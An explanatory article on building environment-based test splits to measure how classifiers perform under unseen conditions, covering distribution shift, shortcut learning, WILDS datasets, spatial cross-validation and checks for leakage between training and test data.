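# Test splits that measure how classifiers perform under unseen conditions

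## How do new conditions differ from new examples?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as a species for a photograph, or "tumour" or "normal" for an image of tissue. Developers fit it to labelled examples, the training set, and then count its errors on other labelled examples, the test set. Both sets usually come from a random split, in which someone shuffles a pool of examples and sets part of it aside for testing. This practice assumes that training and test data are independent draws from a single distribution, as Stanford AI Lab explains in a post on distribution shift. Researchers call such data i.i.d., short for "independently and identically distributed".

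Under that assumption the test score has a clear meaning. Write $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss of a classifier $f$ on an input $x$ with true label $y$ (say 1 for an error and 0 otherwise). The average loss over a distribution $P$ is the risk,

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

The average loss on held-out draws from $P$ is an unbiased estimate of $R_P(f)$, and it becomes more precise as the number of draws grows. If the pool came from three hospitals, $P$ describes the patients, scanners and staining methods of those three, and a random split puts slides from all three in both the training and test sets. A fourth hospital has its own distribution $Q$. Ten times as many test slides from the first three would give a more precise estimate of $R_P(f)$ but leave $R_Q(f)$ as unknown as before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, states that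 unless something ties $Q$ to $P$, a classifier can be perfect on every observed example and arbitrary on inputs from $Q$.

### Environments and shortcuts

An environment, or domain, is a set of conditions under which all data come from one distribution. It may be a hospital, a camera, a year or a data source. The investigator chooses where one environment ends and the next begins. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets for studying changes between environments. It treats each reviewer as an environment in a dataset of product reviews, and each combination of year and world region as an environment in a dataset of satellite images.

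Animal classifiers can make many more errors on pictures from new cameras than on new pictures from the cameras used in training. A camera trap is a fixed camera triggered by heat or motion, so the background hardly changes from one picture to the next. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained classifiers on pictures from ten cameras in the American Southwest. The error rate was 19.06% on new pictures from those cameras and 41.04% on pictures from nine others. The region and the species were the same, and the overall mix of species was similar enough that Beery and colleagues doubted it could explain the increase in errors. *WildIng* (2026) studies the problem at a coarser scale, with one collection of pictures from African savanna and another from the semi-arid southwest of the United States.

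A camera-trap picture shows an animal and the hillside behind it. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every environment, while the hillside is an environmental feature because its relation to the label changes between environments. If one camera overlooks a coyote trail, its hillside predicts "coyote" well in both the training pictures and any test pictures that a random split sets aside. A classifier that relies on this correlation has learned a shortcut. Beery and colleagues give an anecdotal example from a commercial recognition service, which labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

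Scenery probably explains only part of the difference in error rates between familiar and new cameras. Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which does not remove the effects of lighting and viewpoint. The error rates fell to 8.14% for familiar cameras and 19.56% for new ones, halving the difference from 22 percentage points to 11.

The standard way of training, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does not discourage shortcuts. It chooses the classifier with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data, and a shortcut lowers that average. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset simple enough to work through by hand. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in any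 environment. They also coloured each digit red or green. According to *Fishr* (2021), a green digit belongs to the 5–9 class with a probability of 90% in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

If the two training environments supply equally many images, colour predicts the label 85% of the time. When shape and colour disagree, colour is more often right, so the most accurate rule on the pooled data uses only colour. That rule would be 85% accurate on a random split of the training data, but it is 10% accurate in the test environment.

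### Data as a mixture of environments

Koh and colleagues give this a compact form. Let $P_d$ be the fixed distribution of environment $d$. Training and test data are both mixtures, that is, weighted averages of the environment distributions with non-negative weights that sum to one:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d.$$

All the difference between training and test now sits in the weights $q$, and the main problem settings follow from which weights are zero.

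In domain generalisation, the training and test data have no environments in common. For example, one WILDS dataset contains tissue images from five hospitals, and the test images come from a hospital that supplies no training images. In subpopulation shift, every test environment also appears in the training data, but the proportions change. For example, a filter for abusive online comments must work for comments about each of several demographic groups, some of them rare in the training data. Some datasets combine the two kinds of shift. The satellite images in WILDS date from before 2013 for training and from 2016 onwards for testing, so the test years are new, but the same five world regions appear in both sets. Koh and colleagues point out that the distinction can also blur when a test environment is very rare in the training data.

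The algebra makes clear why these settings need different tests. Risk is an average, so the risk on a mixture is the same weighted average of the risks in its parts:

$$R_{\text{test}}(f)=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}R_d(f).$$

If a classifier errs on 5% of examples in environment A and 30% in environment B, its overall error is 7.5% when A supplies nine tenths of the data and B the rest, and 27.5% when those proportions are reversed. Both figures can be calculated from a random split by scoring each environment separately and weighting the two error rates. In domain generalisation, every $R_d(f)$ in the sum is for an environment with zero weight in training, so reweighting the scores from the training environments cannot produce it.

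Measuring how new conditions affect a classifier requires an environment-based split, which assigns whole environments rather than single examples to training or test. Such a split can provide two test sets. The seen-environment test set (often called in-distribution, or ID) contains new examples from environments that also supplied training data. The unseen-environment test set (out-of-distribution, or OOD) contains examples from environments that supplied none. The environment gap is the score on the first set minus the score on the second. For Beery and colleagues' uncropped pictures, it is 22 percentage points of accuracy.

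The settings also usually differ in which error researchers try to reduce. Koh and colleagues typically measure the average error for new environments, but for changed proportions they measure the error in the worst environment, because an average can hide a high error in one environment. Their satellite classifier correctly labelled 55.3% of the test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, a region with far fewer images.

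Three terms describe how two distributions over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ can differ. Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, while $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed. Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$, the frequency of each label, while $P(X\mid Y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class, stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) defines concept shift as a change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

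These categories overlap. If coyotes become rarer but look the same, that is label shift, but $P(Y\mid X)$ changes too, because by Bayes' rule a blurred grey shape is now less likely to be a coyote. A new environment can bring any one of these shifts or several at once. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the exchange of matter and energy between ecosystems and the atmosphere, distinguishes failure under a changed $P(Y\mid X)$ from failure under a changed $P(X)$. To separate them, it reweights the test errors to match the distribution of training inputs, which works only where training and test inputs overlap.

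### Three senses of extrapolation

Researchers often describe a test on new conditions as a test of extrapolation. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) remark in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that the word has no single agreed meaning, and it is used in at least three ways. It can mean prediction in an environment that supplied no training data, prediction under a distribution that is not a mixture of the training distributions, or prediction on inputs outside the training support, which is the set of inputs that the training distributions can produce.

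Each meaning implies the one before it, but not the other way around. A mixture produces only inputs that one of its parts produces, so data beyond the support are also beyond every mixture. A distribution beyond every mixture must involve some environment that was not in training.

A hospital formed by merging two hospitals that supplied training data inherits the patients, scanners and laboratories of both. It is an unseen environment by name and date, but if the merger changed nothing else, its distribution is a weighted average of the two old ones. A classifier's risk there is then the same weighted average of its risks at the two old hospitals, which a test set from seen environments has already measured.

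The test environment of Colored MNIST is not a mixture of the training environments. In any such mixture, a green digit belongs to the 5–9 class with a probability between 80% and 90%, while in the test environment the probability is 10%. The test images still lie within the training support, because red and green versions of every digit occur in training. A weighted combination of the training environments can match the test environment if some weights are negative. Weights of −7 on the 90% environment and 8 on the 80% environment give exactly 10%. Rosenfeld and colleagues, who adopt the idea from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, call a combination bounded affine if its weights $\lambda_e$ sum to one and are no lower than a fixed limit $-\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ would have to be at least 7. Negative weights can produce negative probabilities, so in general they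 apply to the environments' risks and not to the distributions. A later section covers theorems on what ERM can guarantee inside and outside the mixtures.

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of inputs beyond the support, although the task is to predict a number, the formation energy of a crystal, rather than a class. Li and colleagues repeatedly removed one group of materials from training and tested on that group. When they removed oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside the region that the training data covered, and on those the model explained almost none of the variation in energy. When they removed magnesium just as completely, 76% of the magnesium compounds lay inside the covered region. These percentages depend on the model, because Li and colleagues judged coverage from a two-dimensional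 projection of the network's internal representation.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turn the difference between new inputs and new relations into two measures. Let $z$ range over the features that do not determine the label, with density $p$ in training and $q$ at test. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both. Then

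$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{S}}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

They call the first diversity shift and the second correlation shift, and both lie between 0 and 1. In Colored MNIST, with colour as $z$ and the two training environments pooled equally, diversity shift is 0 and correlation shift is 0.75. In Beery and colleagues' camera-trap data, diversity shift dominates. Most of the datasets that Ye and colleagues measured showed mainly one kind of shift, and most of the training methods they tried beat ERM on at most one of the two groups of datasets. A good score in an unseen environment with one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence of a good score under the other. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this division and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

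### The convex-hull argument

Interpolation and extrapolation also have a geometric meaning. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The mixtures above are a convex hull of distributions. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) take the convex hull of the training inputs instead. A new input inside this hull counts as interpolation, and one outside it as extrapolation.

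By that definition, almost all prediction on high-dimensional data is extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. At $d=100$ the threshold is already about eleven trillion points. CIFAR, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 dimensions. Replacing pixels with a pretrained network's internal representation did not bring many more test images inside the hull. In 30 randomly chosen dimensions of that representation, the training hull contained about 1% of the test images of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and none of CIFAR's.

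Those are ordinary test sets, with no change of conditions built in. A new picture from a familiar camera and a picture from a new camera both lie outside the hull, so the criterion does not help someone designing a split to tell them apart. A point outside the hull can also still be inside the support, since a new draw from the training distribution is within the support by definition. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites the hull argument to motivate methods that predict beyond the support, but the argument alone does not show that such methods are needed. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalises, and call for better geometrical definitions.

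Whether a test image counts as interpolation or extrapolation also depends on the space in which one draws the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the last hidden layer of several small networks to eight dimensions, in some cases four, without losing accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images fell inside the training hull, and an image's closeness to training examples predicted correct classification better than whether it fell inside the hull. He used the standard test sets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the uncoloured original of Colored MNIST. So the same kind of test set can count as nearly all extrapolation or nearly all interpolation, even when the conditions under which the pictures were taken stay the same.

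## How is a dataset divided so that whole conditions are held out?

Whoever divides the data must decide which test examples count as new based on where the examples came from and where the classifier will be used, because the geometry of the inputs does not determine this. The same archive of tissue slides can be used to test a classifier on new hospitals, later years or both, and the classifier may do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

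### Building the split

The construction takes six steps.

1. State what will differ in deployment. A hospital group that plans to install a tumour classifier at newly acquired sites will meet new scanners and new staining methods. A group that will keep using it at its present sites will meet only later patients and gradual changes in equipment. These two plans call for different splits of the same data.

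2. Choose the variable that defines the environments. Koh and colleagues use the experimental batch for pictures of cells and the code repository for a program that completes source code. Where no suitable variable is on record, the designer has to compute one. For molecules, they use the scaffold, a cluster of compounds with similar structure.

3. Map every example to an environment, and check that the environments are coarse enough. In the WILDS images of wheat fields, an environment is one photographic session, with its own place, time and sensor. Two sessions in neighbouring fields could look almost identical. Koh and colleagues therefore put whole countries on one side of the split or the other, which keeps such pairs together.

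4. Assign whole environments to training, validation and test. Developers use the validation data for choices such as when to stop training. For the satellite images of land use, the years between the training and test periods, 2013 to 2015, go to validation. A later section discusses whether validation environments should be new ones.

5. Set aside some examples from the training environments as the seen-environment test set. Without them there is no environment gap to measure. Several slides from one patient have to stay on the same side here too, a problem that belongs to the next section.

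6. Check label balance. Suppose tumours make up half of the slides at five hospitals and a tenth of those at the sixth. A useless classifier that always answers "normal" would be 50% accurate at the first five and 90% accurate at the sixth.

Koh and colleagues handle label balance in several ways. Their tissue images contain equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, and each training batch of cell pictures contains one example of every class. The camera-trap pictures keep their natural species proportions, which differ between cameras. Koh and colleagues evaluate classifiers on these pictures with macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms into a score for each species and then averages the scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

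Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, reduce the middle steps to two functions. Their task is to forecast the movements of road users, but the construction works equally well for a classifier. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of examples. A characterisation function $c$ turns each example into a description, and a splitting function $f$ marks each description as seen or unseen:

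$$c:\mathcal{S}\to\mathcal{E},\qquad f:\mathcal{E}\to\{\text{seen},\ \text{unseen}\}.$$

The function $c$ maps each example $s$ to a description of its condition, and $f$ assigns that description to the training or test side. Two examples with the same description therefore always go to the same side. The choice of $c$ determines how the test examples differ from the training examples, and the choice of $f$ determines which descriptions the test covers. A designer can change either function without changing the other.

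Navarro and colleagues applied this scheme to about 45,000 traffic scenes in three ways. In the first, $c$ counts the road users that don't influence the recording car, and $f$ withholds the 15% of scenes with the highest counts. In the second, $c$ scores how much danger the car has to anticipate, and $f$ again withholds the top 15%. In the third, $c$ describes the road map's layout as a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups the maps, and $f$ withholds the clusters most clearly separated from the others.

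As a control, Navarro and colleagues also divided the scenes at random in the same proportions and retrained every model. They measured the distance between the true final position and the nearest of six predictions. Averaged over five models, this error was 0.6% higher on the test part than on the seen part under the random split, and 21%, 11% and 13% higher under the three designed splits. The 21% figure reflects two changes, because they also deleted the irrelevant road users from the withheld scenes. All the seen scores come from validation data, so they may slightly overstate performance if the developers also used those data to choose between versions of a model.

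Unseen conditions can be easier than familiar ones. The withheld road maps were mostly long, straight corridors with few crossings, while the training maps included complicated junctions. A simple predictor was given no information about the map or other road users, and its error was about 5% lower on the withheld maps than on the familiar ones.

### Crossing hospitals with years

Two conditions often change at once, and a split can separate their effects. For example, a hypothetical archive contains 3,600 cases, 200 from each of six hospitals (A to F) in each of three years. The designer withholds all cases from hospital F and all cases from 2023 from training.

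| | 2021 and 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals A to E | 2,000 cases for training and the seen-environment test | 1,000 cases, only the year new |
| Hospital F | 400 cases, only the hospital new | 200 cases, both new |

From the 2,000 cases, the designer might set aside 400 at random, 40 from each combination of hospital and year, as the seen-environment test set, which measures performance on new patients under familiar conditions. The 1,000 cases from the five original hospitals in 2023 measure how well the classifier would perform if those hospitals used it for another year. The 200 cases from the held-out hospital in 2023 most closely match selling the classifier to a new hospital that year. The held-out hospital's 400 cases from earlier years don't match any possible deployment, because those years have passed, but they help separate the effect of place from the effect of time.

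Suppose accuracy is 92% on the seen-environment test set, 90% when only the year is new, 84% when only the hospital is new, and 80% when both are new. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points for the new year, 8 for the new hospital, and 12 for both together, which is 2 points more than the sum of the separate drops. This extra drop might occur if hospital F bought an unusual scanner in 2023. With test sets of these sizes, however, its standard error is nearly 4 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

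A function $f$ with only two values would merge the three unseen groups into one test set of 1,600 cases. Accuracy on this set would be about 87%, close to the accuracy for a new year alone, because 1,000 of the 1,600 cases come from familiar hospitals. A buyer at a seventh hospital would then expect too high an accuracy.

The finer division leaves less data for training. Withholding only hospital F would leave 3,000 cases for training and seen-environment tests, compared with 2,000 here. Withholding only the 200 cases from hospital F in 2023 would leave 3,400, but it would test only a new combination of hospital and year, because the classifier would have trained on cases from hospital F in earlier years and from other hospitals in 2023.

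Some conditions are nested, as when each task belongs to only one search space (a list of settings and their permitted values). Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, collected 557,100 records of programs searching for good settings, covering 3,095 tasks in 102 search spaces. Each task has 180 records, because six search methods ran 30 times on it, and a random split would put some of those records in the training data and others in the test data. Klein and colleagues instead keep each task whole. They withhold 60 tasks whose search spaces occur in training and 249 more from seven new search spaces. Every task in a new search space is also new, so no test group has a new search space but familiar tasks.

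### The five parts of a WILDS dataset

The software package for WILDS divides a dataset into up to five labelled parts. In the datasets with unseen test environments, they have these roles:

| Part | Source of the examples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `train` | Training environments | Fitting the classifier |
| `id_val` | New examples from the training environments | Tuning |
| `id_test` | New examples from the training environments | Seen-environment test |
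| `val` | Environments absent from training | Tuning |
| `test` | Other environments absent from training | Unseen-environment test |

In these datasets, `test` without a prefix usually means examples from new conditions. This can confuse newcomers, because elsewhere it usually means new examples from familiar conditions. The dataset of online comments, which tests subpopulation shift, is an exception, since its `test` split contains new articles but no new demographic groups.

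Six of the ten datasets (camera traps, wheat, land use, wealth, product reviews and source code) have all five parts. The tissue dataset has `id_val` but no `id_test`, so a developer who tunes on `id_val` has no unused data from seen environments left for testing. The molecule dataset has neither, and its test molecules all come from new scaffolds. To measure the performance gap between seen and unseen scaffolds, a developer would have to set aside some of the training molecules.

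### What each design can support

A dataset can be split by a name, a date, a location or a measured quantity, and the claim the test supports depends on which variable is used.

| Design | What the designer withholds | Claim it can support | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-environment-out | Each environment in turn | How well the training procedure does, on average, in another environment of this kind | One training run per environment |
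| Time cut-off | Everything after a date | Performance in the next period | Everything that changed over time changes together |
| Spatial blocks | Whole areas of a map | Performance in places away from the sampled ones | Too severe if deployment stays near the samples |
| Clusters in feature space | Groups of similar inputs | Performance on inputs of an unfamiliar kind | Depends on the features and the clustering method |
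| Chemical groups | For example, every compound of one element | Performance on that kind of new chemistry | Groups can overlap and differ greatly in size |
| Extremes of a variable | The highest or lowest values | Performance beyond the training range | Little evidence about gaps inside the range |
| Combinations | Pairings that never occur in training | Recombination of familiar values | No evidence about new values |

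Leave-one-environment-out is a form of cross-validation in which each environment serves once as the test set. With the six hospitals, it takes six training runs, each on 3,000 cases and tested on the other 600. The six scores show the spread between hospitals as well as the average, but each score comes from a different classifier. If the developers then train a final classifier on all six hospitals, it has no score from an unseen hospital, and the average is only an indirect estimate of how it will perform at a seventh.

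Years need a different kind of split, with a time cut-off that puts earlier data in the training set and later data in the test set. If a split held out only 2021, the classifier would train on data from 2022 and 2023 and might benefit from equipment or habits that did not yet exist in 2021. The drawback of a cut-off is that scanners, patients and diagnostic rules may all have changed since that date, and the score measures only the combined effect of these changes.

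When nobody recorded the environments, a designer can hold out clusters of similar examples instead. In 2018, Meredig and colleagues proposed leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation for predicting the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting. An algorithm groups the materials by their features, and the designer withholds each group in turn. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a paper on a commercial platform for materials development, explains why to avoid random folds. Scientists tend to measure many small variations on a few successful materials, so a random split leaves close relatives of most test materials in the training set. *Clustering Superconductors Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2022) likewise attributes unrealistically high scores in earlier superconductor studies to ordinary cross-validation on highly clustered data.

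A held-out cluster is new only in terms of the features used to form it. If two teams describe the same materials by different features, they will withhold different groups, and their scores will not be comparable. The software in *MatFold* (Witman and Schindler, 2024) avoids this by splitting on chemistry and crystal structure, so every model gets the same test sets. The user can withhold single crystal structures, compositions, chemical systems (the set of elements in a compound), individual elements, or crystals of one symmetry class.

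Witman and Schindler tried these criteria on a model that predicts how much energy it takes to remove an atom from a crystal. They had 1,670 energies from only 250 crystals, so a random split usually leaves other energies from a test crystal in the training set. The average error was lowest for the random split and rose with each step from withholding whole crystals to compositions to chemical systems. For a crystal from an unseen chemical system, the random split understated the expected error by about 30%. When they withheld single elements, the error was about 2.5 times that of the random split.

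The measured benefit of collecting more data also depended on the criterion. More training examples clearly reduced the error for new crystals, compositions and chemical systems, but not for compounds of an unseen element. A team using only the random split would have seen the error level off quickly, and might have stopped collecting data that would still have helped with new compounds of familiar elements.

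Elements are difficult to hold out because each compound contains more than one. Withholding iron removes every compound that contains iron, including those that also contain oxygen. If oxygen occurs in 90% of the materials, withholding it leaves only 10% for training, so MatFold lets the user keep such common elements permanently in training. The user can also keep all two-element compounds there. With that option, a model tested on "held-out" iron has already trained on simple iron oxide, so the test compounds contain iron in unfamiliar combinations, but iron itself is no longer new to the model.

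*FIRE-GNN* (Hsu, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2025) used MatFold to test models of crystal surfaces. Every surface that contained ytterbium, zinc, holmium, tungsten or technetium, about a tenth of the data, was held out for the test set. The remaining surfaces were divided between training and validation so that all surfaces cut from one crystal stayed together. The models were therefore validated on new crystals of familiar elements and tested on surfaces with at least one element absent from the training data.

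A stricter test of whether a model works beyond its training range is to withhold the extremes of a variable. *AI-Driven Discovery of High-Temperature Superconductors via Materials Genome Initiative and High-Throughput Screening* (2025) describes an experiment that trained three models on superconductors with transition temperatures below 89 kelvin and tested them on the top tenth, at 89 kelvin and above. The typical error was 36 to 38 kelvin for all three. One was a random forest, which averages values from its training data and so cannot predict anything above the training maximum. A classifier has a similar problem if the designer withholds a class, because a standard classifier can only output labels it was trained on. For classifiers, it makes more sense to withhold the extremes of an input property, such as image brightness or a patient's age.

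*Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019) compared several of these designs on one task. A neural network saw a row of pictures that followed a rule, such as a steady increase in the number of shapes. It then had to choose which of four pictures continued a second row by the same rule. The rule could apply to any of seven attributes, including line colour and shape size, each with ten possible values.

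One test of neural networks on artificial puzzles withheld the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 from training, so that all but the lowest lay between values used in training. Another withheld 6 to 10. In a third, the networks trained on 42 of the 49 possible pairings of an attribute in the first row with one in the second, and were tested on the other seven, whose attributes had all occurred in training. The hardest questions offered four candidate answers that each followed some rule, so guessing would score 25%. Networks whose training included such questions scored 93% with the in-between values withheld, 83% on the new pairings and 62% with 6 to 10 withheld. The order of difficulty may differ for other kinds of data. But because accuracy depended so much on which values were withheld, "tested on unseen values" is too vague a description of a test.

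### Should test areas lie far from the training areas?

Ecologists have argued for years about how far a test set should be from the training set. They measure something at a limited number of sites, train a model to predict it from satellite and climate data, and use the model to map it elsewhere. If the sites are tightly grouped, a random split tests the model mostly on places next to its training sites, which tend to resemble them (spatial autocorrelation). Spatial cross-validation separates the test sites from the training sites, often by dividing the map into blocks and withholding whole blocks, as Roberts and colleagues recommended in 2017.

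In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to model forest biomass, the mass of living vegetation. The model predicted more than half of the variation in biomass when they split the data at random, but almost none when they separated the training and test sites in space. It had therefore learned little that applied far from the training sites, although its map might still be fairly accurate close to the sampled forests.

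In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) objected to withholding large blocks of sites to measure a map's accuracy, which is an average over a fixed area. If the sites are spread across that area, most points on the map lie near one of them, and withholding a large block makes the model predict over distances it will rarely face in use. They tested this in a simulation, treating a biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth so they could calculate the real error everywhere. Spatial cross-validation severely overstated the error when sites were placed randomly. But when sites were tightly grouped, random cross-validation considerably overstated the accuracy, as Roberts, Ploton and their colleagues had warned.

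Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample instead. The investigator randomly selects test locations from the whole area to be mapped, with a known selection probability for each location, and measures the true value at the selected locations. The average error on this sample, weighted to account for any differences in those probabilities, is an unbiased estimate of the map's error, regardless of spatial autocorrelation. The equivalent for a tumour classifier would be a random sample of labelled cases from the hospitals that will use it. Both kinds of sample are often impractical, because field visits are expensive and the future hospitals may have no labelled cases yet.

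Later work looks for a split that imitates deployment when no such sample exists. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) review these methods in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*. One of them matches distances. Let $G(r)$ be the share of points on the map that have a training site within distance $r$, and let $\hat G(r)$ be the share of withheld sites that have a remaining training site within $r$. The aim is to choose the test folds so that the area between the two curves is small:

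$$W=\int_0^\infty |G(r)-\hat G(r)|\,dr.$$

If the typical point on the map is 2 km from a training site, the typical test site should also be about 2 km from one. If the model will be used in a region 100 km away, the folds should be about that far apart. The matched split resembles a random one in the first case and spatial blocks in the second. Another approach keeps the folds as they are and gives more weight to the test errors that best represent deployment.

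Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation with four arrangements of sites: random, partly biased, tightly grouped, and confined to a region outside the one to be mapped. Random cross-validation was too optimistic whenever the sites were not randomly placed, and blocks generally separated training and test sites by longer distances than the map required. Matched folds gave reliable estimates in the first three arrangements. Linnenbrink led the development of the matching method, so an independent repetition would make the result more convincing.

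All the cross-validation methods underestimated the model's error when it had to predict for a separate region, because no way of dividing the sampled sites can reproduce conditions that occur at none of them. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore propose reporting the error estimate only for the part of the map where the satellite and climate values resemble those met in cross-validation. The estimates were closer to the true error there.

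Part of the disagreement arises because judging a predictive model and measuring the accuracy of a particular map are different purposes. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) found clear benefits from spatial separation for judging models in its own simulation, but describes the finding as unlikely to carry over to map accuracy. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned a relation that holds elsewhere has reason to test it at locations far from the training data, even if the map will never cover them.

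The same reasoning applies to the invented hospitals. If the classifier will be used only at hospitals A to E, the 1,000 cases from 2023 match that use, and the lower score at hospital F would understate its performance. If it will be used at a hospital with a type of scanner that none of the six has, even the score at hospital F may overstate its performance there.

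## Are the held-out conditions really unseen?

Withholding every case from hospital F keeps its files out of the training set, but the classifier may still have been exposed to F's patients, scanners or stains. Hospital F may share patients with hospital A, the developers may have used images from all six hospitals to set a brightness scale, or they may have started from a network that someone else trained on similar images. Any of these can make the score at F overestimate how well the classifier would do at a new hospital.

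### Patients, sources and copies in two environments

Suppose a tenth of the cases at hospital F belong to patients hospital A treated earlier, and A's slides of those patients are in the training set. If the classifier is right on 98% of these cases and 80% of the others, its measured accuracy at F is 81.8%. If half the cases were shared, it would be 89%. Each hospital issues its own record numbers, so the developers have to find the overlap by matching patients on details that both hospitals hold, such as name and date of birth, in coded form if privacy rules require it. They should then remove the shared patients from the training set. Removing them from the test set instead would change the test population, since patients who move between hospitals may be sicker than those who stay.

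Overlap within the familiar hospitals has the opposite effect, making the environment gap look too large. If one slide from a patient is in training and another is in the seen-environment test set, the score on that test set is too high. Assigning all of a patient's slides to either training or test prevents this.

Two environments with different names can also share a source. If hospital F sends its slides to A's laboratory for staining and scanning, F's images come from equipment already represented in the training data. Scanner serial numbers and laboratory names in the file records often reveal this. The designer can redefine the environments by laboratory, or keep the split and describe it as a test of new patients on familiar equipment.

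Comparing files finds exact copies easily, but it misses crops, changes of format and second pictures taken a moment later. A near-duplicate search represents each example as a list of numbers and finds the training example closest to each test example. Someone then looks at the closest pairs and usually deletes the training copy of any duplicate. If many pairs link the same two environments, both environments should go on the same side of the split. Koh and colleagues kept neighbouring wheat fields together for this reason.

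### Preprocessing fitted on all the data

Developers often rescale their data before training, for example with $x'=(x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of the pixel values. If they calculate these over all six hospitals, the data from hospital F affect the scale of the training data. This rarely matters much, but a step that uses the labels can do more damage. For example, if developers use data from all six hospitals to pick the 50 measurements, out of 10,000, that best separate tumour from normal tissue, they have partly fitted the classifier to hospital F.

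You can check every such step at once by deleting F's files, preparing the training data again with the same random seed, and comparing the result with the original. If any value changes, F influenced the training data. The solution is to fit every step on the training environments alone and apply it unchanged to F. Leave-one-environment-out requires fitting every step again in each round.

Some developers instead rescale each hospital's images by that hospital's average, which requires images from the new hospital but no labels. This is reasonable if future hospitals will supply images before they start using the classifier. The score then measures how well the classifier performs after being adjusted to each hospital.

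### Distance to the nearest training example

A designer can check a whole split by measuring how far each test example is from the training data. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, did this for a task in which they could list every possible example. They generated about seven million arithmetic programs with at most six operations on a single number. A neural network received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced them. This task is program synthesis, but the checks also apply to classification.

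Voigt and colleagues defined two distances between programs. The semantic distance compares the shapes of the programs' output curves, and the syntactic distance compares the structure of their expressions. For each distance, they represented every program as 32 numbers and measured the straight-line distance between these representations. They fitted the representations on test and training programs together, which is harmless here because the network never received the representations.

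They then built two kinds of split. In a density split, training and test sets cover the same range of programs but sample regions of that range at different rates. In a support split, the two sets come from separate regions. Voigt and colleagues drew a boundary around the 80% of programs nearest the centre, trained on the programs inside it and tested on those outside.

A boundary does not guarantee distance, because a program just outside it can be almost identical to one just inside. So they also calculated, for each test program $t$, the distance to the nearest program in the training set $T$:

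$$\delta(t)=\min_{s\in T}d(t,s).$$

The values stayed close to zero for test programs inside the boundary and were clearly higher for those outside it. In the hospital example, the seen-environment test set shows what distance is normal for new patients under familiar conditions. If the distances for hospital F look the same, F is not new in any way the representation records.

The results depended on that representation. The network's success rate with a single attempt was 18.8% inside the boundary and 13.0% outside when the boundary followed syntactic distance, but 13.1% on both sides when it followed semantic distance. Programs with unfamiliar behaviour were no harder if the network could write them with familiar structures.

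The semantic distance also ignores some real differences. Voigt and colleagues standardised the outputs before comparing them, so $x$ and $x+x$ have the same representation although they compute different values. With photographs, one representation may capture mainly the animal and another mainly the background, so pictures from a new camera would look similar to the training pictures under the first but not the second. A very small distance is a good reason to inspect a pair of examples, but a large one does not rule out overlap in something the representation omits.

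A density split is not necessarily an easy test, because new frequencies alone can greatly reduce performance. A network trained on programs sampled for varied behaviour solved 30.5% of test programs sampled in the same way, but only about 10% of those sampled for varied structure.

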